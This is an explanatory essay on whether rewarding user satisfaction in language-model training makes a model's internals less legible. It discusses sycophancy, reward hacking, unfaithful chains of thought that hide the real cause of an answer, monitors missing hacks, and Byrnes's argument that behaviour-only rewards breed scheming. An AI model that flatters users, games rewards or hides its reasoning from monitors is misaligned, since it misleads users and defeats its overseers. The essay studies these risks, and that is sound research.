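# Can one reward for user satisfaction also keep a model's internals legible? Arguments for and against a trade-off

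## What does it mean to reward user satisfaction and to keep a model's internals legible?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of this later training uses a reward, a number that scores each answer, and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A satisfaction reward estimates how much a user or rater approves of the answer, while a verifiable reward comes from checking the answer, for example by running a program against tests.

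Neither kind of reward describes how the network arrived at what it wrote. To learn that, researchers can study the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token), its weights, or the reasoning text that many recent models write before they answer. The legibility of a model's internals is how well an observer with specified tools can use these materials to work out what actually produces the output. The dispute is over whether training a model to earn a higher satisfaction reward makes this harder.

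Suppose a user asks a model which of two coffee grinders to buy and hints that they prefer the expensive one. The model recommends the expensive grinder and cites its build quality. Suppose also that the hint caused the recommendation, so that if the user had hinted at the cheap grinder, the model would have recommended that one and found something to praise in it. The user is pleased, and the advice may even be sound, but build quality is not why the model recommended the expensive grinder.

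### From comparisons to a single number

Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on preference training that people can usually tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Developers therefore tend to collect comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the resulting reward averages over the preferences of people who disagreed in more than a quarter of cases.

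A second network, the reward model, turns the comparisons into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs one number, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, under which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Let A be the answer that recommends the expensive grinder, with a score of 1.2, and B a franker answer that recommends the cheap one, with a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. The reward model thus predicts that 73% of raters would choose A.

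To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log P(preferred answer) over all the comparisons. If the rater chose A, this pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if the rater chose B, it adds 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores closer together. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%.

Lambert writes that a reward model compresses qualities such as helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, along with the raters' culture and the interface they used. We can't tell from the 1.2 whether raters liked the grinder answer because it was thorough or because it agreed with the buyer. Comparisons also show only which answer is better, not by how much. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that, for this reason, even unlimited, noiseless comparisons can leave a model well short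 of the best one that training could have reached.

The reward model receives the prompt and the answer, but nothing from inside the network that wrote the answer. A model that compared the two grinders' parts and bearings before writing the same words would therefore get the same score of 1.2.

### Training against the number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to score well on the learned reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

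maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model at the start of this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers that π produces. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from π, and it measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of π₀. The penalty is meant to keep the model in the region where the reward model is still accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

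*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, uses β = 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit. At 0.05, the penalty for an answer that has become three times as likely as it was at the start is 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055, which lowers the grinder answer's 1.2 to 1.145. This penalty is small enough to allow large changes in the model. At the objective's exact optimum, the odds of A against B equal their original odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). For a reward difference of 1.0, that factor is 2.7 when β = 1 and about 485 million when β = 0.05. A modest preference among raters can therefore become a near-certainty in the model, although a finite training run need not come anywhere near this optimum, and the same β can constrain the model more in one setup than in another because reward models differ in the scale of their scores.

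The KL penalty depends only on a model's outputs, so two networks with the same output distribution receive the same penalty even if their internal workings are entirely different. The penalty therefore does not directly protect whatever made the starting model legible.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the optimal solution so that the reward appears as β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons:

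−log σ( β · log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] ).

The DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and has the most effect on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Researchers can still compute the satisfaction reward from the probabilities of the trained and reference models, but they have no separate reward network to examine.

### How single is the single reward?

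Commercial developers rarely train on approval alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a case at Meta that comes close to literally rewarding user satisfaction. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would attach a heart to a chatbot's message, which users did for about 0.1% of messages. They combined this reward with one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3), and varied only the weight on hearts. Combining several goals into one weighted objective is called scalarisation.

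| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned to say goodbye because users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. With the largest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished talking. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way its designers did not intend.

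OpenAI met a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The time frame matters because the same person, such as the grinder buyer, may approve of the answer today and resent it in six months.

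### Three things called legibility

The word covers at least three properties, and a model can have any of them without the others.

Legibility of activations is what interpretability researchers study most directly. One of their tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a given property from a model's activations. For the grinder case, they would record activations from conversations in which the buyer does or does not hint at a favourite, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If it could, the information would be present in the activations, but the model might not use it. Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that people can name each feature, and one might track a buyer's enthusiasm. To study the mechanism itself, researchers use circuit analysis, tracing which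 components pass information to which. They test their account by replacing the activations that carry the hint with activations from a conversation without one and checking whether the recommendation changes.

The intervention matters because a clear reading can be wrong. Linear attribution, which credits each component with its direct contribution to the score, did not predict causal importance in two production reward models tested with *reward-lens* (2026), a library that applies such tools to reward models. Whether activations are legible also depends on who examines them and with what tools. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers declined to measure honesty because they considered the model a "big black box" whose beliefs they could not infer. Probes are an attempt to infer those beliefs.

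A model's account of its own reasoning is faithful to the degree that it identifies the factors that caused the output. The account can be a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer, or a self-report, which is an explanation that it gives when asked. In the grinder example, a faithful chain of thought would show that the model noticed the buyer's fondness for the expensive grinder and looked for arguments in its favour, rather than discussing only burrs and motors.

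Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give some reason to expect reasoning text to be informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, they argue that on hard enough tasks a model of the standard design has to use its chain of thought as working memory, because it cannot carry out a long series of steps within its activations alone. On easier tasks, it may reason in text without needing to. The grinder recommendation is an easy task, so the network could choose its answer before writing any reasoning, and the text would then not need to mention the hint.

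Monitorability, a looser standard than faithfulness, is how well an observer can predict a property of the model's behaviour from its chain of thought or other traces. A rambling, incomplete chain of thought that happens to mention the buyer's wish could be quite monitorable. Self-reports raise a further difficulty, because a model may detect an influence without disclosing it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning taught models to detect what had influenced them but not to state it. Reinforcement learning improved disclosure, but the explanations became shorter and more precise, and possibly less useful to an overseer who needs context.

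Since activations and stated reasons can disagree, researchers need to measure them separately. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between intervening and abstaining, used probes to read the type of intervention represented internally and compared it with the type named in the reasoning text. In the grinder example, the same method might find that the activations represent "the buyer wants this one" while the chain of thought discusses build quality. That model would have legible activations and unfaithful reasoning, and an observer could discover the unfaithfulness only because the activations were legible.

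The clarity of an answer is separate from the legibility of the model's internals. Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* shows two answers to the same question from versions of Tülu 3, an open model, before and after preference training. The earlier version writes plain paragraphs, while the later one gives similar information in numbered points with headings. Raters tend to like such formatting, and it may well help a reader, but it is no evidence about the mechanism that produced the text. The grinder recommendation could be a well-organized list of pros and cons and still result entirely from the buyer's hint.

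Confusing these properties makes some evidence look more relevant than it is. For instance, Han and colleagues list "interpretability challenges" among their findings, meaning that a sentiment classifier and a reading of samples gave them only a coarse idea of how the model's behaviour had changed. That is a problem for developers, but this finding does not measure activations or faithfulness.

### The trade-off claim and its opposite

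People who expect a trade-off between satisfaction and legibility may hold any of three claims:

- The impossibility claim: no training on one satisfaction reward can preserve legibility.
- The tendency claim: such training tends to reduce legibility, though there may be exceptions.
- The conditional claim: such training reduces legibility only under conditions that researchers can identify.

The impossibility claim is false if taken literally, because with a large enough β, training barely changes the model, which stays as legible as it was. A more useful version of the claim covers only training that raises the reward substantially, and compares legibility before and after with the same tools. One clear counterexample would refute this version. Its supporters need a proof, since no number of failed attempts to find a counterexample would establish it. The most likely source of a proof is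 results about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

A few counterexamples would not refute the tendency claim, because it is about what happens on average. Korbak and colleagues suggest one way it could be true, which they present as a possibility, not a finding. If developers optimise final answers to look good to a preference model, the pressure on the answers could spread to the chain of thought, because the same weights produce both. To test this, researchers would have to compare models with the same starting point and amount of training but different rewards, because any further training changes a network somewhat.

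*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) already provides a worked case of the conditional claim. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models from the same base, one on a reward that matched the stated task and one on a reward that favoured something else. One of their three tasks resembles the grinder. The model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, and the mismatched reward was higher when it favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. The models learned to do so in at least 93% of cases, while a monitor that read their reasoning scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across all the tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. When Yan and Hewitt added a description of the actual reward to the training prompts, monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage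 points, depending on the metric. The condition here is a gap between the task stated in the prompt and the behaviour that is rewarded, and much of the damage was reparable. However, the rewards were fixed rules and did not involve human approval.

The tendency claim and the conditional claim can both be true if the harmful conditions are common in practice. A satisfaction reward has this kind of gap whenever raters approve of something the user did not ask for, such as agreement.

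The opposing claim is that developers can substantially raise a satisfaction reward without making the model's internals less legible as a result. The weakest version is that some training procedure does this, which simply denies the impossibility claim. A stronger version is that ordinary training does it, and the strongest is that training on human approval helps keep the internals legible.

One argument for the bolder form relies on Zhao and colleagues' model of this training, in which the network learns to route queries to circuits it already acquired in pretraining. They cite a growing body of evidence that later training mostly reinforces existing abilities. If that is right, tools that can read the circuits before training should still read them afterwards. The grinder model would already have had one circuit for comparing products and another for echoing a buyer's wishes, and the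 reward would only send more queries to the second. But Zhao and colleagues adopted this simplified model to prove a theorem about task performance, and they did not measure legibility. The argument is also stronger for activations than for faithfulness, because a perfectly readable circuit for pleasing the buyer can still produce a paragraph about build quality.

Korbak and colleagues also make an observation that could support the boldest form of the claim that there is no trade-off. They observe that when models were trained by pretraining followed by RLHF, nearly all the pressure on them came from text that people had written or judged. Reinforcement learning on outcomes lacks that pressure, and models trained this way may drift away from legible English. On this view, human approval has helped keep reasoning text readable, although readable text can still be unfaithful. Someone who denies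 the trade-off can accept that a model became less legible during training but deny that the satisfaction reward caused it. If they are right, the same starting model trained equally hard on a verifiable reward should lose at least as much legibility.

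## Why might optimising for approval make a model's internals harder to read?

The general argument for a trade-off uses very little that is specific to language models. It has four premises:

1. Raters judge only what the model outputs, so the satisfaction reward depends on nothing else.
2. Many internal mechanisms can produce the same output, and some are easier to read than others.
3. A readable mechanism uses up something, such as capacity in the network, that could otherwise raise approval.
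4. Training is strong enough to find such savings and take them.

If all four premises are true, training on approval makes a model's internals less legible. Premises 1 and 2 alone imply only that the reward does not protect legibility. In the grinder example, a network with separate, easily named features for price, build quality and the buyer's hint gets the same reward as one that tangles them together. The argument needs scarcity to show that training favours the tangled network.

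### One unit of capacity

Suppose training divides a network's capacity between polish (p), meaning anything that raters notice and like, and readable mechanism (m), so that p + m = 1. Let the reward be √p. Each addition to polish raises the reward by less than the one before, but it always raises it, so the reward is highest when p = 1 and m = 0.

Now suppose the reward is √p + 0.5√m, which could be the case if readable mechanisms also helped the model give better answers. At the optimum, moving a little capacity between the two uses doesn't change the reward, so 1/(2√p) = 0.5/(2√m). This gives m = p/4, hence p = 0.8 and m = 0.2. Keeping a fifth of the capacity readable lowers the polish term by about 11%, from 1 to 0.894.

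| Reward | p at the optimum | m at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| √p | 1 | 0 |
| √p + 0.1√m | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| √p + 0.5√m | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| √p + 0.4m | 1 | 0 |
| √(p × m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The result depends on the shape of the second term as well as its weight. The curve √m is infinitely steep at zero, so any positive weight preserves some readable mechanism. With the straight line 0.4m, readable mechanism adds 0.4 per unit while polish adds at least 0.5, so all the capacity goes to polish. In the last row, polish adds nothing to approval without readable mechanism, and approval is highest when the two are equal.

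If capacity is not scarce, nothing pushes m down. Suppose the reward is √p again, but raters can't notice polish beyond p = 0.7. The reward is the same for every m from 0 to 0.3, so a network that starts at m = 0.3 can stay there. A larger network doesn't remove the scarcity by itself. With ten units of capacity and a reward of √p with no ceiling, all ten still go to polish. But the extra capacity makes small benefits of readability count for more. If the reward is √p + 0.4m, the best split of the ten units is p ≈ 1.6 and m ≈ 8.4.

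### What the theorems prove

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the √p case. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. The proxy strictly increases with each attribute it includes. The possible states of the world are those where C(s) ≤ 0, and C, which works like a budget, strictly increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. Under these conditions, if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed budget to raise an included one, which would improve the proxy.

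This outcome isn't necessarily bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, because the person may care little about what was lost. A second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's overall utility below any chosen level. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Legibility can fall no further than a network that no one can read at all, so the theorem applies only if such a network would be bad enough. In the capacity example, losing all of m lowers √p + 0.5√m only from 1.118 to 1.

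The condition on C matters most for legibility because it requires that increasing any attribute uses more of the budget. Applying the theorem to legibility therefore assumes the scarcity premise, so the theorem can't be used as evidence for that premise.

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. A teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, the tasks are substitutes, and a bonus for test scores draws effort away from thinking skills. If effort on one makes the other cheaper, the tasks are complements, and the bonus increases both. When the teacher does some of each, the best bonus is a fraction with the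 numerator

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the marginal benefits of the measured and unmeasured tasks, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises. C₁₂ is positive if the tasks are substitutes and negative if they are complements. If they are strong enough substitutes, the best bonus can be zero or negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result about a home contractor. The burden on the contractor depends only on total effort, so the tasks are perfect substitutes. The job is worth nothing without the unmeasured work, such as attention to detail. The contractor will also do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Under these conditions, any bonus for the measured task drives the unmeasured work to zero, so the best contract contains no bonus.

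The legible structure in a network before preference training is a bit like the effort that the contractor supplies without a bonus. A reward for approval might draw capacity away from that structure. However, a network has no aversion to effort, and the contractor result depends on perfect substitution. The theorem does not show whether polish and legibility are substitutes in a language model, which is an empirical question.

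Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multi-task model to AI training. They assume that quality has at least two dimensions, that the evaluation does not cover all of them, that behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that total effort is finite. They also assume that each dimension depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. The AI's behaviour depends on the evaluation with weight λ and on the developer's true goals with weight 1 − λ. They prove that effort on an unevaluated dimension never exceeds what the developer would choose, and is lower whenever both are positive.

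Suppose the developer's true goal is √p + 0.5√m, the evaluation rewards only √p, and λ = 0.8. The effective weight on √m then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and m falls from 0.2 to about 0.01.

Wang and Huang claim that the result holds for any alignment method, but they accept that an unevaluated dimension can "free-ride" on effort put into a correlated, evaluated one, which weakens the distortion. They leave experimental tests to future work. Their dimensions are qualities of a task's output, and it isn't obvious that the legibility of a model's activations is one.

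*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when raising one reward can lower another. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Two rewards are hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the first reward but lower on the second. For example, suppose a household wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the household would rather have the two rooms cleaned. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs among the robot's eight possible choices of rooms.

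The main theorem assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend on the current situation and action. It also assumes that the set of available policies contains an open set, which roughly means that for some policies every small change in the action probabilities is also available. Under these assumptions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and two linear functions that never disagree over an open region must point in the same direction unless one is constant. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies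 differently and doesn't give them all the same value.

A language model may not satisfy the open-set condition. It could receive far more contexts than it has weights, so the policies it can reach are probably a small subset of all possible policies. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets without an open subset allow unhackable pairs and others don't. Hackability also means only that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it, and most pairs of rewards also allow changes that raise both. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt guarantees of safety, but it doesn't establish the tendency claim, let alone the impossibility claim.

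### From behaviour to mechanism

A more basic obstacle to applying this theorem is that legibility cannot be one of its two rewards. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, two networks with identical behaviour receive the same score on every possible reward, even if only one of them is legible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. The function from input text to output scores fully describes what a model does, but interpretability requires understanding the computation behind it.

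Two networks can produce the same output with very different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that output the same image of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search, and had orderly internal representations. The other was trained by ordinary gradient descent and had disorganised ones, "fractured and entangled" in the paper's terms.

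In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that respond identically to inputs at a chosen delay but differ in how their parts interact. Experiments on inputs and outputs at that delay can't tell the two apart, however many are run, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. They also trained 30 recurrent networks to perfect accuracy on a parity task, which asks whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. In ten of the 30 networks, the size of this group changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

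These results are good evidence that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They are weaker evidence that those mechanisms differ in legibility, since a circuit of three units may be as easy to read as a circuit of two. The argument also needs evidence that networks with higher rewards tend to have less legible mechanisms, which these results don't provide.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute can be any feature of the world that people care about, including the state of a network's internals. Their theorem about omitted attributes would then cover legibility, but only if legibility competes with approval for a limited resource. That resource could plausibly be the network's activations. A network might represent more facts about buyers' tastes by letting several features share the same units, which would make each unit harder to interpret. None of these theoretical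 papers measures whether optimising for approval encourages this sharing.

Written reasoning is a partial exception, because a chain of thought is itself output. A score for whether the reasoning is in plain English is a reward over behaviour, so Skalse and colleagues' framework can represent it. Faithfulness is harder, because it depends on what the model would have recommended after a different hint, which a rater cannot tell from the answer.

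### Readable structure may be useful

People who reject the trade-off can reply that readable structure helps a network do its job. If so, the reward in the capacity example changes from √p to √p + 0.5√m, or even to √(p × m), and training preserves m without anyone asking for it. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of complements, although in their model the complementarity lies in the worker's costs, and here it lies in the reward.

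Kumar and colleagues suggest that disorganised representations can harm generalisation, creativity and continual learning. If so, a model with orderly internals would give better answers to unfamiliar questions, and raters would reward it for them. But the orderly and disorganised networks they compared produced the same image, so order gave no advantage on that task. A satisfaction reward would favour orderly internals only if training included prompts unfamiliar enough for those internals to improve the answers.

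In the comparison, gradient descent produced the disorganised network without any reward for human approval. The disorder may therefore come from the training method, in which case training on a verifiable reward could have the same effect. That would support the view that satisfaction rewards are not to blame, but the model could still be hard to read.

Models that have been through further training can still contain legible mechanisms that experiments can verify. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits, and one about a refusal mechanism, in seven instruction-tuned language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. By intervening on the models' activations, they confirmed 220 of the claims about circuits at their chosen error rate. They did not compare the models with their versions before instruction tuning, so the result doesn't show how much the tuning reduced legibility.

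### Users may value true explanations

Many people would rather know the real reason for a recommendation than read a pleasant but made-up one. If raters reward true explanations, optimising for approval no longer seems to conflict with faithfulness.

Raters can reward only what they can recognise, and the paragraph about build quality looks just like a true explanation. Suppose a model divides its capacity between polish (p), making explanations look true (a) and readable mechanism (m), so that p + a + m = 1. If the reward is √p + 0.5√a, it is highest when 0.8 of the capacity goes to polish, 0.2 to making explanations look true and none to readable mechanism. Wang and Huang make a similar point about accuracy. If raters struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from wrong but pleasing ones, the reward gives too much weight to pleasing people, and the model becomes sycophantic.

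The reply is more convincing where a true explanation is hard to fake, or where users eventually learn the truth and the reward reflects their long-term satisfaction. Even then, the reward would favour truthful reports, which a network can produce from activations that researchers cannot read.

### Training stops short of the limit

The theorem about omitted attributes describes where optimisation ends if it converges. Preference training, with its KL penalty, usually stops much earlier. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper with several others that discuss limiting optimisation as a remedy for imperfect objectives.

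Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, within some neighbourhood of the starting point, any improvement in the proxy improves the person's overall utility if two conditions hold. The proxy must include the attributes that add the most utility per unit of budget at the starting point. The optimiser must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to gain an included one. Without efficiency there is no such guarantee, because the optimiser might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain.

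The capacity example shows how much legibility can be lost even if this reply is correct. If the developer wants to maximise √p + 0.5√m and training starts at p = m = 0.5, the initial value is 1.061. Training on √p alone raises it to 1.118 when m reaches 0.2. Further training lowers it, but it stays above 1.061 until m falls below 0.02. The developer could therefore lose 96% of the readable mechanism and be no worse off overall.

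*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy until the true reward falls below that of the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. By the *Correlated Proxies* definition, a run that ends at m = 0.1 involves no reward hacking, although it has made the network much less legible.

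Stopping early therefore protects legibility only if the first improvements in approval do little to reduce it. This may be the case, since a network with unused capacity can produce more polished answers without losing any readable mechanism. Zhao and colleagues' description of training as routing between existing circuits also supports this possibility. The argument from stopping early is a good reply to the claim that legibility must fall to its minimum, but a much weaker reply to the claim that legibility tends to fall.

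### Byrnes on rewards that depend only on behaviour

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Steven Byrnes makes an argument that doesn't depend on the model having limited capacity. He imagines an AI that designs a solar panel and also tells people about its work. If the same reward trains both its planning and its choice of words, the AI may learn to say whatever helps the panel project succeed. Byrnes thinks the part of the network that chooses words should have a separate reward for clear and honest communication, though he says he has no specific plan for this. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the remaining tasks to another.

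Byrnes later extended the argument to what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on a system's visible actions and their effects. Nearly all the rewards used on language models are of this type. Such a reward can punish a lie only if someone catches it. Because raters miss some lies, training reinforces honesty inconsistently, but it consistently reinforces being honest except when one can get away with lying. Byrnes expects the second tendency to win out, so that sufficiently powerful systems trained this way will end up scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave. He suggests that this could develop gradually, with a system first failing to mention something minor, then becoming illegible, and finally actively covering its tracks.

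In the grinder example, the explanation "I chose this one because you seemed to want it" will probably get a lower rating than one that praises the build quality. Training then favours the false explanation, however much capacity the network has. But this pressure applies to the model's written output, and the activations that represent the buyer's hint could remain readable.

Critics have raised several objections:

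- **Supervision needn't be perfect.** It only has to be good enough that the model can't systematically exploit its gaps, and AI assistants could help supervisors keep up as models improve. Byrnes accepts that this might stop a model from sliding very far towards deception. He still thinks that the model would want to deceive whenever it was sure of success.
- **Honesty is the simpler rule.** Training might therefore favour it over honesty with exceptions. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning already teaches systems rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.
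- **Developers use RLHF constantly without producing schemers.** Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to the weakness of RLHF. Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, developers limit how much the weights change, and the tasks are short. He is more worried about much heavier training on verifiable rewards.
- **The argument applies to other rewards too.** If a reward also depended on a model's activations, training could favour activations that merely look sincere. Byrnes partly agrees, since he thinks that some rewards of this kind, such as rewards for curiosity, have the same problem.

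The objection about RLHF matters most here. Byrnes says his prediction concerns systems more powerful than those RLHF now produces, so the lack of scheming in current models neither confirms nor refutes it. His argument also covers verifiable rewards, which depend on behaviour just as satisfaction rewards do. The two kinds of reward could still affect explanations differently. A program passes or fails its tests whatever reasons the model gives for writing it, but a person rating an answer also reads the reasons in it and may prefer false ones.

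## What must be assumed about the independence of satisfaction and legibility?

It is tempting to call satisfaction and legibility independent, since an answer can please a user whether or not anyone can read the network that wrote it. Someone could infer from this that training on approval leaves legibility alone, or that nothing prevents legibility from collapsing. But the claim of independence can mean at least four things, and none of them implies another:

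- Across a set of answers, the satisfaction score and the legibility score are uncorrelated.
- The gradients of the two scores are orthogonal, so a small change in the weights that raises satisfaction as fast as possible neither raises nor lowers legibility.
- For any given output, the rater's score does not depend on the network's internals.
- The errors in the two measurements are independent, so whatever makes a rater overestimate satisfaction does not also inflate the estimate of legibility.

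### Uncorrelated scores

Suppose a developer samples many answers about coffee grinders from one model and scores each for user satisfaction and for legibility, meaning how well a probe can read the buyer's hint from the activations. If the two scores are statistically independent, keeping only the answers that users like best does not change average legibility.

Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence, because it rules out only a linear relationship. For example, if satisfaction is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and legibility equals 1 when satisfaction is 0 and equals 0 otherwise, their correlation is zero. But keeping only the most satisfying answers lowers average legibility from 1/3 to 0.

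A correlation found in one model's answers also may not hold after training, because training changes the model. For example, Han and colleagues' model learned from users who were leaving, and then said goodbye even when users were not leaving.

### Gradients in parameter space

The gradient of a score is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the score fastest. Let g_S be the gradient of satisfaction and g_L the gradient of legibility. If training moves the weights by η · g_S, where η is a small step size, then

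change in legibility ≈ η (g_S · g_L) = η × |g_S| × |g_L| × cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradients. The formula requires a legibility score that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the average confidence of a probe in the right answer.

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a magnitude of about 1/√d. This is 0.001 in a million dimensions and about 0.00001 in a network with seven billion weights. If the satisfaction and legibility gradients both have length 1 and their cosine is −0.001, a small step along the satisfaction gradient lowers legibility by a thousandth as much as it raises satisfaction. The cosine is also as likely to be positive as negative. If the gradients are independent in this sense, training for satisfaction should therefore do almost no first-order harm to legibility, but it shouldn't protect legibility either, because nothing in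 the update raises it again if something else lowers it.

The argument from limited capacity requires a consistently negative cosine between the two goals' gradients, so it assumes the goals are not independent. In the capacity example, the gradients of √p and m are orthogonal when polish (p) and readable mechanism (m) can vary freely. The constraint p + m = 1 leaves only one direction of movement, along which every gain in p is a loss in m, so the two goals are directly opposed. The theorem about omitted attributes relies on the same kind of constraint. A claim of orthogonality is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which changes the network can make.

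Orthogonality at the start of training also may not last. Suppose a network has two weights, with satisfaction S = θ₁ and legibility L = θ₂ − θ₁². The gradient of S is (1, 0) and the gradient of L is (−2θ₁, 1), so their inner product is −2θ₁. At θ₁ = 0 the gradients are orthogonal, and a small step along the gradient of S leaves legibility unchanged to first order. But moving θ₁ from 0 to 1 lowers legibility by 1. If training takes ten steps of 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.01 and the last by 0.19. With L = θ₂ + θ₁², the same steps would have raised legibility by 1, so we can't predict from orthogonality at the start whether legibility will rise or fall.

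In this example, a network can have both high satisfaction and high legibility. Raising θ₂ by 1 as well would have restored all the lost legibility without affecting satisfaction. Training on S never raises θ₂, because S doesn't depend on it. A developer could therefore see legibility fall steadily even though the two goals don't conflict. Such a fall would support the tendency claim but not the impossibility claim.

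*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which studies training one network on several tasks, calls two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. It proposes removing the conflicting part of each before updating the weights. At θ₁ = 0.5 in the example, this would change the satisfaction gradient from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Satisfaction would then rise half as fast, and legibility would stay constant to first order. *Gradient Vaccine* (2020) points out that this method implicitly sets a target cosine of zero for every pair of tasks, which is too low for tasks that could help each other. Satisfaction and legibility would be such a pair if readable structure improved the answers.

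Experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that measured angles are a poor guide to where training ends up:

- *Recon* (2023) tracked the angles throughout training and found that removing conflicts at each step made later ones only slightly rarer, and sometimes more common.
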